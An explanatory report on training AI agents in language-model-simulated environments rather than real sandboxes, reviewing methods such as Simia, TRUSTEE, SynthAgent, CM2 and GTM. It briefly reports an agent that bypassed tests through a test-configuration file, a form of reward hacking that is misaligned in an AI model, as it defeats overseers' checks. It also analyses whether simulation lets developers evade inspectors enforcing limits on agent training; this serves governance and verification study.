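# Training AI agents in simulated environments instead of real sandboxes

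## What a sandbox does in agent training, and what simulation replaces

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that works on a task over many turns. On each turn it takes an action, such as running a command or clicking a link, and uses the result to choose the next action. Developers teach agents much of this skill through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These attempts usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated place on a computer where the agent's commands really run but should not be able to harm anything outside. A growing body of research replaces the sandbox with a second model, which reads the agent's command and writes what a computer would probably have returned, without running the command.

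Engineers like simulated sandboxes because real ones are laborious to build and expensive to run in bulk. Simulation also matters for AI governance, because some writers propose permitting AI tools while restricting autonomous agents. Anyone enforcing such a rule would want to know whether a developer is training agents. Large numbers of sandboxes are a visible sign of agent training, but that sign may disappear if a model can replace them.

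### The training loop

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026), a report on the sandbox platform of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, divides RL into three stages. In the rollout, the current model reads files, runs commands and receives their output until the attempt ends. In the reward stage, a program scores the attempt, for instance by checking whether tests pass. In the update stage, the RL algorithm uses those scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

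*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for coding tasks at Amazon. Each task consists of an issue (a written report of a problem in a program), the program's repository at a fixed version, an image for creating the sandbox, and a set of tests. The agent runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training program extracts the patch (the changes the agent made), applies it in a second sandbox created from the same image, and runs the tests there. The test result becomes the reward.

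Amazon's runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn rewards into weight updates. The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass the tests, those two score about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. The update then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

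The model runs outside the sandbox. At Amazon, the model runs on AI chips and the sandboxes run on ordinary processors, and the two exchange commands and outputs over the cluster's network. In the rollouts that Yan and colleagues sampled, the sandbox sat idle for 74–91% of its lifetime, waiting for the model's next action. Simulation would remove the part of this setup that runs on ordinary processors.

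### What the sandbox supplies

The most common kind of sandbox is a container, which packages the programs and dependencies a task needs. It runs separately from everything else on the machine but shares the machine's kernel (the core of its operating system). Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. DeepSeek's platform also offers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and provide stronger isolation but use more computing resources, and a lighter service for short scripts. Containers are convenient but not necessary. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes RL for coding agents that doesn't use containers during training, although the final evaluation still used the standard container-based procedure.

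Every sandbox executes the agent's actions and returns the software's actual output as the observation, including error messages that nobody designing the task foresaw. Huang and colleagues point out that the sandbox must therefore be close enough to a real machine to run unmodified package managers, build tools and browsers.

The sandbox also keeps state. If the agent installs a library on turn 3, the library is still there on turn 30. Amazon's service keeps a single command-line process running across calls, so the working directory and any background programs persist.

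Each attempt also needs a reset sandbox, because GRPO compares attempts with one another, and the comparison means little unless they all start from the same state. Starting each sandbox from a fresh image achieves this. Cleaning up a used sandbox is harder, because the usual commands for restoring a repository leave other changes in place. Yan and colleagues therefore record a baseline that also covers installed packages, system and home directories, the time zone and running processes. If their service cannot restore that baseline after grading, it deletes the sandbox.

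Finally, a sandbox yields an outcome that a program can check. This is a good argument for real execution, often the main one, and it makes real execution the standard for judging simulators, but the check is less reliable than it looks. Yan and colleagues took the 500 reference patches (the known correct solutions) of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks, and found that 15 of them received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of these when outbound network traffic was blocked. One of their earlier agents had used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests altogether. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, guards against similar tricks by hiding the repository's history during the attempt and by putting network restrictions in a component that the agent cannot modify. Under GRPO, a false pass also distorts how the other attempts in its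 group are scored, because it raises the average they are compared with.

Agent training can use millions of sandboxes. Amazon created 3.1 million for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 running at once. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 machines, serves around 3 million sandboxes a day and has held about 380,000 at once, though these figures include evaluation as well as training. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of how well language models imitate environments, gives the cost of building real environments and their narrow range of scenarios as the reasons for replacing them with a model.

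### Real and simulated transitions

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats an environment as a system with a hidden state $s_t$. For a computer, this is the full content of its disks, memory and running programs at turn $t$. The agent never sees the whole state, only the history $h_t$ of earlier observations, actions and rewards. Given that history, its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. In a real transition, the action changes the hidden state with probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ that reveals part of the result.

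A simulated transition skips the state. A model with weights $\theta$ predicts the observation directly:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$$

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a predictor a text world model when its output is text. It may have to predict a webpage, a terminal output, the response of a software interface, or a user's reply. Some simulators also keep a structured record of the state, but the simplest kind has only the history. If the history lacks a fact about the simulated computer, the simulator has to supply it from general knowledge and keep it the same from then on.

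Suppose the task is to repair a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. In a container, the agent first lists the directory. The operating system reads the entries on disk and returns two names, a program file and a test file. The agent edits the program file on disk, then runs the test. The Python interpreter loads the edited file, computes the answer for 1900, compares it with the expected one, and reports a pass. If the agent had left out a bracket, the interpreter would have raised a syntax error, even if no one had noticed the mistake.

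With a simulator, the agent issues the same three commands, but they go as text to a language model, along with the task description and the history of the interaction so far. For the listing, the model writes two file names, copied from the task description if they are there and invented if they are not. For the edit, it writes a confirmation, but there is no file to change, so the edit exists only as text in the history. For the test, the model has to work out from that text whether the repaired function would give the right answer for 1900, and then write the report that a test program would have printed. It may well get this right, but it may also report a pass despite the missing bracket, or a failure in a file that the directory never contained. *EnvSimBench* attributes such errors to a basic tension between models that generate text and software that follows deterministic rules.

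Whether the sandbox is real or simulated, the agent sends text and receives text back, and the update stage processes the resulting rollout in the same way.

### Four parts, each real or simulated

Most people use "simulated training" to mean that a model supplies the tool responses, as in the example. A tool here is any program or service that the agent can call. A model can also supply three other parts of a training task, and developers mix them freely.

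| Part | Real version | Simulated version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool response | Output of an executed command or a live search | Text that a model predicts |
| User | A person who states a request and answers questions | A model playing a person with a goal |
| Task | An issue from an actual repository | A request that a model invents |
| Reward | An executed test | A model's verdict on the rollout |

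Simulation can replace part or all of a sandbox. A customer-service agent might query a real database while a model plays the customer, and a coding agent might work in a real container on a bug that a model made up. Li, Wang and colleagues describe fully simulated systems in which one language model writes the tool responses and decides the reward, so training needs no deployed environment. Users are hard to simulate because real people are vague and changeable, while a general-purpose model playing a person tends to be too cooperative. The same survey cites an experiment in which agents succeeded far less often when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user.

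"Trained in simulation" is therefore an incomplete description. For someone looking for sandboxes, it matters most whether the tool response and the reward are simulated, since both otherwise require a computer to execute something. An agent that works in a container still needs it if only the user is simulated.

Training or testing on replayed logs is easy to confuse with simulation. Li, Jin and colleagues give the example of Mind2Web, which stores snapshots of websites and compares the agent's proposed action with the one a human took. A log contains only the consequences of actions that somebody once performed, so it has no result for an agent that tries something else. A simulator produces a result for any action, although that result may be wrong.

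In the other practice, a language model writes a program that serves as the environment. Li, Wang and colleagues also count this as a kind of world model, but they put it in a clearly separate category because the language model writes the environment and a computer executes each transition. One such project has produced more than 1,000 environments, each backed by a small database. The content is invented (a shop and its orders, say), but the agent's actions really do change the database. These environments still need processors to run on and a separate state for each attempt, so for the purposes of an inspection they belong with sandboxes.

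### Why an inspector would look for sandboxes

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is one of several proposals to permit AI tools but not agents. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers should build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can do, or can easily be made to do, many-step tasks of real-world relevance without significant human oversight. Under his scheme, a developer would have to register the training of a general, highly capable but passive model with a national authority. If the model were also strongly autonomous, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began. Passive systems could also claim a safe harbour from strict liability, but only if their ability to act remained very limited "even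 under modest modification". Aguirre concedes that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep that way.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and they count RL among the sources of risk because a system that maximises reward may acquire goals its developers never intended. They also describe how somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back what happened, and repeating. This is the rollout loop described above, and training a good predictor in it is an obvious way to build on the abilities the predictor already shares with an agent.

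Enforcing a rule of this kind requires a way to see what sort of training a developer is doing. Aguirre mainly relies on a cap on computation, which can be enforced by counting operations, but the count does not show whether those operations trained a tool or an agent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also have inspectors verify that permitted medium-scale training uses only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines inspectors as employees of a verification authority and discusses whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations as ways of finding prohibited research. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that verifying AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and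 new hardware.

Such an inspector would naturally look for sandboxes, because a rule against autonomy is about many-step tasks, and models practise those in sandboxes. There is some evidence that this practice matters. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) found that models generalised better when they had to explore a sandbox to find the material for a task than when the material was in the prompt.

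Finding sandboxes, however, would not prove that a developer is training agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single sandbox service used for RL, evaluations and generating synthetic data, and a developer of permitted coding tools would have good reason to run one like it. The absence of sandboxes is more useful evidence, because a developer without them is probably not training agents. That inference would weaken if developers could train agents in simulation instead.

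### The claim in three premises

The claim is that a developer could train an agent entirely in simulation, leaving no containers or network traffic for an inspector to find. This would defeat a rule against agents only if, among other things, simulation can replace real sandboxes and the agent's skills transfer to real tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to act as the environment for a separate agent, and offers evidence on both conditions. It reports that agents trained in wholly invented worlds generalise to real search tasks, and that one form of simulated training beat training with a live search engine.

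1. Simulation can replace the sandbox during training. Observations written by a model, and where necessary rewards decided by a model, must be enough for a complete RL run. If some actions still need execution, the developer has a hybrid environment and must keep some sandboxes.

2. Training in simulation leaves no container or network footprint. There would be no task images in storage, no bursts of new sandboxes and no traffic from tool calls to outside services. The premise covers only these traces. The simulator is itself a model that has to run on AI chips, and other evidence, such as computation and records, could remain.

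3. The skill carries over to real environments. An agent that succeeds only against its simulator has learned the simulator's habits, and a developer who evaded inspection to get it would have gained little. The premise requires that enough of the skill survives when real files, websites and programs answer the agent's actions.

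## Tool responses written by a general-purpose language model

The simplest simulator is an existing language model prompted to respond as the tool would. The model needs no special training, although some researchers do train models specifically to act as environments. Adding a new tool takes little more than writing a description of it, so an agent can practise on thousands of them.

### What the prompt contains

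*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUSTEE, a method in which one small open model simulates every part of the environment. When it simulates a tool, its prompt contains descriptions of the available tools, the interaction so far, the agent's new call, and the user's actual goal, which the agent may not know yet. The model must first check the call and return an error if the tool does not exist or an argument is missing. If the call is valid, the model writes a plausible result with specific details, such as a file named "ProjectReport 2024 Q1.pdf" rather than "file1.txt", an example given in the prompt.

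Tang and colleagues argue that a simulated tool's responses need not be true. An agent practising with a weather tool has to choose the right tool, give it the right city and date, and read the answer correctly. It can learn all of this even if the simulator makes up the weather. The argument is convincing for tools that look things up, but less so for tools like compilers, whose behaviour the agent needs to learn.

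In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) describe Simia, a method largely from Microsoft that adds a complete reference conversation to the simulator's prompt. If the answer to the agent's call appears there, the simulator reuses it. Otherwise, it invents a reasonable one. In one example, the agent asks for a customer's account details, which the reference lacks. In its reasoning, the simulator notes that they are missing. It then keeps to the reservation details it has and makes up an email address, a street address and a date of birth. Li, Inan and colleagues say that the method works without access to the real test data, but the prompt they print for office tasks has a field for that data.

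In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) give the simulator calls and responses recorded from the same dialogue, so that it can copy their format and stay consistent with their facts. They also tell it to return only the raw result, without explaining errors or suggesting how to fix them.

### A booking and its cancellation

Suppose a customer books a morning flight and then changes her mind. To make the booking, the agent calls a tool with her name and the flight number. An airline's program would store a confirmation code, price, fare class and refund rule in a database. A language model simulating the tool records only what it writes in its reply, which might include the code K7Q2 and a price of $240 but no fare class or refund rule.

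The agent then calls the cancellation tool with K7Q2. The airline's program would find the row and apply the refund rule. The history contains the code and the price but not the fare class, so the simulator has to make up whether the ticket is refundable. It replies that the customer will get her $240 back.

The two replies are compatible so far, but later replies must now treat the fare as refundable, and the simulator has only the text of the history to keep them consistent. If the agent asks for the fare rules, the simulator may describe a non-refundable ticket, because many cheap tickets are non-refundable. If the agent asks for the customer's bookings, the simulator may copy the flight from its first reply and show it as active.

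Contradictions between attempts cause a different problem, because GRPO scores attempts against one another. If the simulator grants a refund in one attempt and refuses it in another, one attempt scores higher even though the agent acted identically in both. The update then reinforces whatever the agent happened to write in the higher-scoring attempt. Real software can be unpredictable too, but a database started from the same image will normally apply the same refund rule every time.

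### Remembering past answers

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, address this problem in a framework called SynthAgent. For each task they keep a list of past calls and the responses to them:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(u_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}, \qquad u_i = (\text{tool}_i, \text{arguments}_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is a call and $y_i$ is the response it received. When the agent makes a new call, the simulator checks the list for a call with the same meaning. If it finds one, it answers consistently with the earlier response. If not, it invents a response and adds it to the list. All attempts at a task share the list, so the refund in the example would have the same result each time.

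The whole list fits in the simulator's prompt because every task has its own small set of invented tools, 4.1 on average. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each produce at most 160 entries, and the average after training was about 30. The simulator can therefore find a match and write the response in a single pass, without a separate search system.

Lyu and colleagues index the list by tool and arguments, so the index doesn't reflect what the agent has done between calls. If the agent looks up booking K7Q2, cancels it and looks it up again, a strict match would return the old answer, with the booking still active. A capable model might notice this and override the match, but the list still works better for tools that look things up than for tools that change something. CM2 has the same limitation because its simulator replays a recorded response whenever the tool name and arguments match exactly,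 and a model writes a new response only when they don't.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that tools that change something are harder to train with. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no instruction training, once with their usual tools and once with tools that keep state. On multi-turn tasks, it reached 7.9% with the usual tools and 1.0% with the stateful ones. The stateful set was also much smaller, so the lack of variety may explain part of the difference. A language model acting as judge had nonetheless rated the stateful simulation's tool responses higher, at 4.8 out of 5 against 3.8, so the simulation a judge prefers is evidently not always better for training.

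### Simulated users

Many tool-using agents need information from a customer as they work, so a simulated environment often needs a simulated customer too. In one of Simia's set-ups, the model that simulates the tool also writes the customer's next message. Lyu and colleagues instead give the simulated customer its own prompt, with facts that the agent can only learn by asking.

A large model invents a task, a workflow for completing it and the tools it requires, then rewrites the request to leave out important details that only the simulated user knows. For example, the agent is told that "The checkout service is returning 500 errors again", but not that somebody has just deployed version 2.1.

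There is a mathematical reason for the vagueness. Let $A$ be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it does than the agent's average action in the same situation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the action's log-probability, which is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that action more likely. Lyu and colleagues show that the size of the expected update has an upper limit:

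$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[A\,g] \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(A)\;\mathbb{E}\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

GRPO trains an agent by comparing its attempts at the same request. If the request spells out every step, the agent does nearly the same thing in every attempt, so the advantage hardly varies and the agent learns almost nothing. The attempts differ more when the agent has to work out what to ask.

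In one invented task, the agent must write a weekly newsletter for an elderly resident. Before using its tool for transcribing voice messages, the agent must confirm that the recording lasts no more than 90 seconds. It asks, and the simulated user replies that the recording lasts 85 seconds and supplies a link. The simulated transcriber then returns a reminiscence about planting marigolds, with a confidence score of 0.96. No recording exists, but the simulator could write a fitting transcript because the user had already mentioned planting flowers with a grandchild.

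TRUSTEE also makes its simulated users harder to deal with as the agent improves. Every task has a difficulty level between 1 and 100, which rises by 3 when the average reward in a batch exceeds 0.5 and falls by 3 when it drops below 0. At higher levels, the user knows less and asks more vaguely, the agent has more tools to choose from, and the judge applies stricter criteria. With this schedule, Qwen3-8B's score on multi-turn tasks rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. When Tang and colleagues fixed the user at the hardest setting from the start, training lowered the score to 32.8%. Adjusting difficulty like this is an advantage of simulation, because a developer can't control how clearly real customers make their requests.

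In CM2, the training program replays the user's messages from a recorded dialogue, so the user doesn't react to the agent. The program stops the attempt if the agent misses a step that the next message needs to make sense.

### Rewards without an executed test

The reward usually has to come from a model as well, because there is no software to inspect. In Simia, o4-mini (a reasoning model from OpenAI) reads the whole attempt and gives 1 for success or 0 for failure. It is instructed not to rely on the agent's own claim that it has finished. This kind of judge can be erratic, so the other methods ask their judges more specific questions.

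Lyu and colleagues derive a list of subgoals from the workflow behind each task. The reward is the average of the share of subgoals the agent completes and the share of necessary questions it asks, but it is zero if the agent does anything the task forbids.

CM2 goes further. GPT-5 reads each recorded dialogue and writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for every turn, at a cost of about $0.10 per dialogue. One item asks whether the agent offered cheaper vans after finding that the payment exceeded the customer's $500 target. For a dialogue of $L$ turns the reward is

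$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\,z_{t,c}$$

where $z_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent satisfied item $c$ in turn $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_{t,c}$ in each turn add up to 1. An item counts only if the agent has already met its prerequisites. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding each step separately. The agent learned faster at first, but training collapsed earlier and more severely, which they attribute to small errors by the judge entering the updates more often. They settled on one reward per attempt.

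Tang and colleagues tested their judge, Qwen3-8B, on 410 attempts whose correctness they mostly knew in advance. It agreed with the labels 87% of the time, but 28% of the attempts it passed were wrong according to those labels. Some of the labels were too strict. A manual check of 20 attempts that an automatic scorer had rejected found that 10 were correct. A model can therefore supply a usable reward for tasks of this kind, but with many more false passes than one would accept from a good test suite.

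### What the agents learned

The table compares the methods and lists, for each one, the baseline that comes closest to isolating the effect of simulation. All scores are percentages. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests tool calls in areas such as trading and vehicle control. OfficeBench tests work across office applications.

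| Method | Agent before training | Simulator | Starting material | Score before and after | Closest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-SFT | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 and o4-mini | 5,000 existing dialogues | τ²-bench, airline and retail: 23.8 → 49.3 | Same model trained on the 5,000 dialogues: 35.7 |
| Simia-RL | Qwen2.5-7B after Simia-SFT | o4-mini | Office tasks involving one application | OfficeBench, two applications: 57.8 → 64.7; three: 27.3 → 34.5 | RL in the real environment: 60.8 and 28.6 |
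| SynthAgent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Descriptions of personas, plus 4,000 maths and search problems | τ²-bench, average of three domains: 18.8 → 43.3 | Same model trained on reasoning problems only: 28.8 |
| TRUSTEE | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Descriptions of web services | BFCL multi-turn: 39.9 → 46.4 | EnvScaler, which runs generated code: 44.5 |
| CM2 | An 8B base model after imitation training | A 30B model | 8,000 machine-written dialogues | τ²-bench, average of three domains: 18.6 → 26.8 | Imitation of the same dialogues: 18.4 |

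Every method improves its agent, but the comparisons support different conclusions.

Simia-SFT uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete rollout, including the customer's request, the agent's reasoning, its calls and the tool responses, and the trained model imitates the agent's part. Li, Inan and colleagues expanded 5,000 dialogues into 90,000 rollouts this way. Models trained on the invented rollouts did better on τ²-bench than models trained on the same number of rollouts from the executed environment, and about as well on two other benchmarks. The invented tool responses therefore did no obvious harm, but some of the improvement probably comes from copying a better agent, because GPT-5 and o4-mini also wrote the agent's part and both score above 60% on τ²-bench. Reinforcement learning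 against the simulator afterwards added only 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

The OfficeBench result compares Sim RL with Real RL directly. Sim RL scored 4 points higher on tasks with two applications and 6 points higher on tasks with three. Li, Inan and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's error messages. When a calendar entry couldn't be made, the real environment returned a fixed, brief notice of failure, while the simulator returned a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then fixed the problem and earned the reward. The simulator was better for training partly because it was less faithful, giving hints that real software doesn't give and that CM2's prompt forbids. O4-mini also decided the reward in the simulated run, so the tool responses may not explain the whole difference.

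Simia's agent also seems to have specialised. Tang and colleagues tested the released Qwen3-8B version and found that it beat the original model on τ²-bench's airline tasks, 38% to 24%, but did worse on retail and telecoms. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks it scored 2%, compared with the original's 39.9%. The tool-call format may explain part of that drop, since some other models in the same tests scored almost nothing until the researchers changed how they asked for tool calls.

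TRUSTEE is the best evidence that this approach doesn't require a model stronger than the agent. Qwen3-8B served as both the agent and every part of its environment, and the agent still improved on all six sets of tasks. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator having information that the agent lacks, such as the user's goal and the tools the task requires. Withholding any of this information from the simulator reduced the gain. Training took about 30 hours on only eight Nvidia H20 chips, four to train the agent and four to run the simulator.

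But the gains for this model are small. The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks, so the rise from 24% to 26% is one extra task solved. The gains in retail and telecoms are three tasks and two tasks respectively. Even on BFCL, the 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlap slightly. Qwen3-8B-Base improved far more, from 8% to 84% on one set of single-turn tasks, but it had no instruction training, so it may mostly have been learning how to write a tool call.

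EnvScaler is a useful comparison because it has a language model write programs that a computer then executes. On BFCL, TRUSTEE scored slightly higher than EnvScaler with Qwen3-8B and slightly lower with the smaller Qwen3-4B, in about a fifth of the training time. The comparison doesn't extend to τ²-bench, because Tang and colleagues report two very different retail scores for EnvScaler there, 42.1% and 4.4%.

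CM2 has a cleaner baseline than most. Zhang and colleagues took a model already trained on one set of 8,000 dialogues and trained it on a second set, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning against the simulator. Imitation left the τ²-bench score unchanged, while reinforcement learning raised it by 8 points. Reinforcement learning also did better by about 10 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and 13 on ToolSandbox, another test with stateful tools. So the model learned more from interacting with the simulator than from imitating its transcripts. How this compares with training on real tools is unknown, because most of the dataset's 5,000 tools never existed in executable form. Even without sandboxes, the run took 64 GPUs for 680 hours.

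SynthAgent's large gain came more from the user than from the tools. The average on τ²-bench was 43.3% when the training tasks hid information that the agent had to ask the user for, but only 28.7% when nothing was hidden, which is no better than training on reasoning problems alone. The training was also only partly simulated. The invented tasks used simulated tools, but the reasoning problems mixed in with them ran in a real Python environment, so the run would still have left something for an inspector to find.

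A bigger simulator does not seem to help much. Lyu and colleagues saw no improvement when they replaced their simulator with one almost eight times its size. When Tang and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter simulator with a 397-billion-parameter model, the agents did worse on most tests, though the researchers suspect that compressing the large model may have harmed it. Writing a plausible response is apparently not the difficult part of simulating tools like these.

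### Tests that are themselves mock-ups

The "real" environments in these results are themselves partly simulated. GPT-4.1 played the customers in Simia's and TRUSTEE's τ²-bench tests, and Kimi K2 played them in SynthAgent's. The tools do execute, and the benchmark checks whether the agent left the environment in the correct final state, but the airline is a small program written for the test. BFCL's multi-turn tasks also supply their own environments. An agent trained with simulated users and tidy invented tools is therefore tested in similar conditions, so a gain on these benchmarks is weak evidence of how it would perform with messy commercial software.

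The overlap between training data and benchmark can be even closer. Simia's 5,000 starting dialogues came from the same distribution as the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench's predecessor. Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 5,000 dialogues that used the benchmark's own airline and retail tools, and an 8B model's score rose from 32.0% to 41.4%. More encouragingly, its telecoms score rose from 22.4% to 37.0%, although the training data did not cover telecoms.

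A few tests are closer to ordinary software. On AgentBench's operating-system tasks, Simia-SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.8% to 34.5%, but training on the original examples alone raised it to 31.3%. Lyu and colleagues tested search with Google's live service. Their 8B agent had seen only 4,000 maths and search examples, but it beat a rival trained on 30,000 such examples by 1 to 12 points on three benchmarks. This suggests that practice with invented tools carries over to a real one, at least when the training also includes some search and reasoning problems.

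### Replacing the search engine

Search is an attractive target for simulation because training requires an enormous number of queries and commercial search engines charge for them. ZeroSearch (2025) builds on Search-R1, an existing method for teaching agents to use a search engine, but replaces the engine with a language model. The model writes documents that a search for the agent's query might have returned. As training proceeds, ZeroSearch lowers the quality of these documents, so the agent has to cope with unhelpful results as well as good ones.

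Tang and colleagues support their own approach by citing its main finding that a simulator with 7 billion parameters trained agents about as well as real search did, and one with 14 billion could do better. Search suits a simulator because a query changes nothing in the world, which makes the contradictions of the booking example less of a problem, and because a language model has already learned many of the facts that its invented documents need. Inventing useful results about last week's news or a company's private files would be much harder. The Qwen team's invented search worlds extend the same idea.

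### What developers report

Published experiments mostly use small models, so they don't show whether leading developers train this way. Lyu and colleagues say that the technical reports for Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2, all from Chinese developers, treat synthetic data as central to agentic reinforcement learning. They add that these developers release neither the data nor a detailed account of how they made it.

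"Synthetic data" includes simulated tools, but also invented tasks that the agent carries out in a real container. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes using simulated tools for breadth and real sandboxes where authenticity matters, especially in coding. According to infrastructure reports from 2026, DeepSeek and Amazon still run millions of sandboxes. Simulated tools are probably now a normal part of agent training, but these developers have not used them to replace sandboxes entirely.

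## Language models trained to act as the environment

General-purpose language models are trained on a lot of text about software, but that text has few examples of what a particular program returns after a particular series of commands. Developers can provide more examples by training a model on recordings of agents at work. Researchers call the resulting model a language world model, or text world model.

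### Learning from recorded interaction

A recording of an agent's attempt at a task contains its actions, the resulting observations, and usually its reasoning. The same recording can train either an agent or a world model. An agent trained by imitation learns to generate the actions. To train a world model, developers remove the reasoning and swap the roles, so the model learns to generate the observations instead.

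Each turn of the recording supplies one exercise. The model receives a description of the environment $c$, the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log M_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid c, h_t, a_t)$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that the real environment returned. The loss is small when the model gives the recorded observations a high probability. An observation usually consists of many tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Developers train ordinary language models with the same objective. Here it applies only to the environment's side of the conversation.

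Some changes in an environment don't appear in the next observation. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of the computer but may produce no informative output. A world model can learn what deletion does only from later turns, such as one where a directory listing no longer includes the file. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may also be too large to write into a prompt, so a fixed description can omit facts that determine what happens next. Training can only help the model guess those facts more accurately.

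### GTM, a small model for 20,000 tools

*GTM* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a "Generalist Tool Model" with only 1.5 billion parameters that simulates more than 20,000 tools. Unlike most world models, it was trained on almost no data from real tools.

To make the data, Ren and colleagues have a language model list fields such as finance and health care, divide them into narrower topics, and invent tools for each topic. They add tools from two existing collections and remove near-duplicates. A language model then writes calls to each tool along with suitable responses. They discard examples with the wrong format, contradictory arguments or a response that doesn't fit the call, using a language model for checks that require judgement. For longer dialogues, they group related tools and spread them over several turns, so that later calls depend on earlier ones. They also introduce four kinds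 of error into valid calls (a wrong data type, a missing argument, an extra argument or a nonsensical value) and pair each faulty call with an error message.

GTM therefore imitates another model's predictions of what 20,000 tools would return. A larger model acting as judge accepted 89% of GTM's responses, averaged over single calls, longer dialogues and faulty calls. It accepted 61% from GTM before this training and 86% from a 14-billion-parameter model, which is larger than GTM. Most of the improvement over the 14-billion-parameter model came from faulty calls. However, the judge checked for correct format and sensible content without real tool responses for comparison.

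Ren and colleagues then used GTM to train agents, which they tested with real tools. In the search experiment, the agent's score rose from 0.328 to 0.418 with GTM and to 0.424 with a real search engine. Each training step was about six times faster with GTM, although a single simulated query was only about twice as fast as a real one. The real search service accepted only 40 requests a minute, which probably explains much of the difference. During training, GTM also received the correct answer to each question, which a search engine doesn't need, and wrote its search results around that answer.

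Even when given the answers, GTM did badly at simulating a document-retrieval tool unlike any in its training data. The agent's accuracy reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed, which Ren and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. An agent that trained with GTM for 30 steps and then switched to the real tool reached 0.41, about the same as an agent that used the real tool throughout.

Their last experiment did use real data, recorded from a tool that compiles and runs CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics chips) and reports any errors and the running time. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GTM on these results, it predicted with 91% accuracy whether a kernel would compile and with 96% accuracy whether it would work correctly. But high accuracy was easy to reach because most of the test kernels were faulty, and GTM recognised only 71% of the ones that worked. An agent in training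 would therefore often get no credit for correct code. Training with GTM was 11 times faster than training with the real tool, but after 40 steps, 5% of the GTM-trained agent's kernels ran at least as fast as the standard version, compared with 8% for an agent trained with the real tool.

To see how far the approach might extend, Ren and colleagues collected descriptions of over 39,000 real tools from an online marketplace. Only a little over 20% of the two collections overlapped. Many of the tools outside the overlap manage servers or connect to a specific service such as Slack or GitHub. The researchers consider these hard to simulate without access to the underlying systems.

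### DreamGym's experience model

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a training system developed mainly at Meta. Its simulator, called an experience model, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on recordings from three test environments: WebShop, a mock online shop; ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks; and WebArena, which contains working copies of several kinds of website.

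The experience model writes a simplified version of what these environments return. For a shop page, it writes a clean list of the page's elements instead of HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. Most of that code has nothing to do with shopping, so leaving it out gives the model much less to predict and reduces the training data it needs. However, the agent learns to read these lists rather than web pages. When Chen and colleagues move an agent to a real environment, they have to convert the real observations into the same form, using either fixed rules or another small model.

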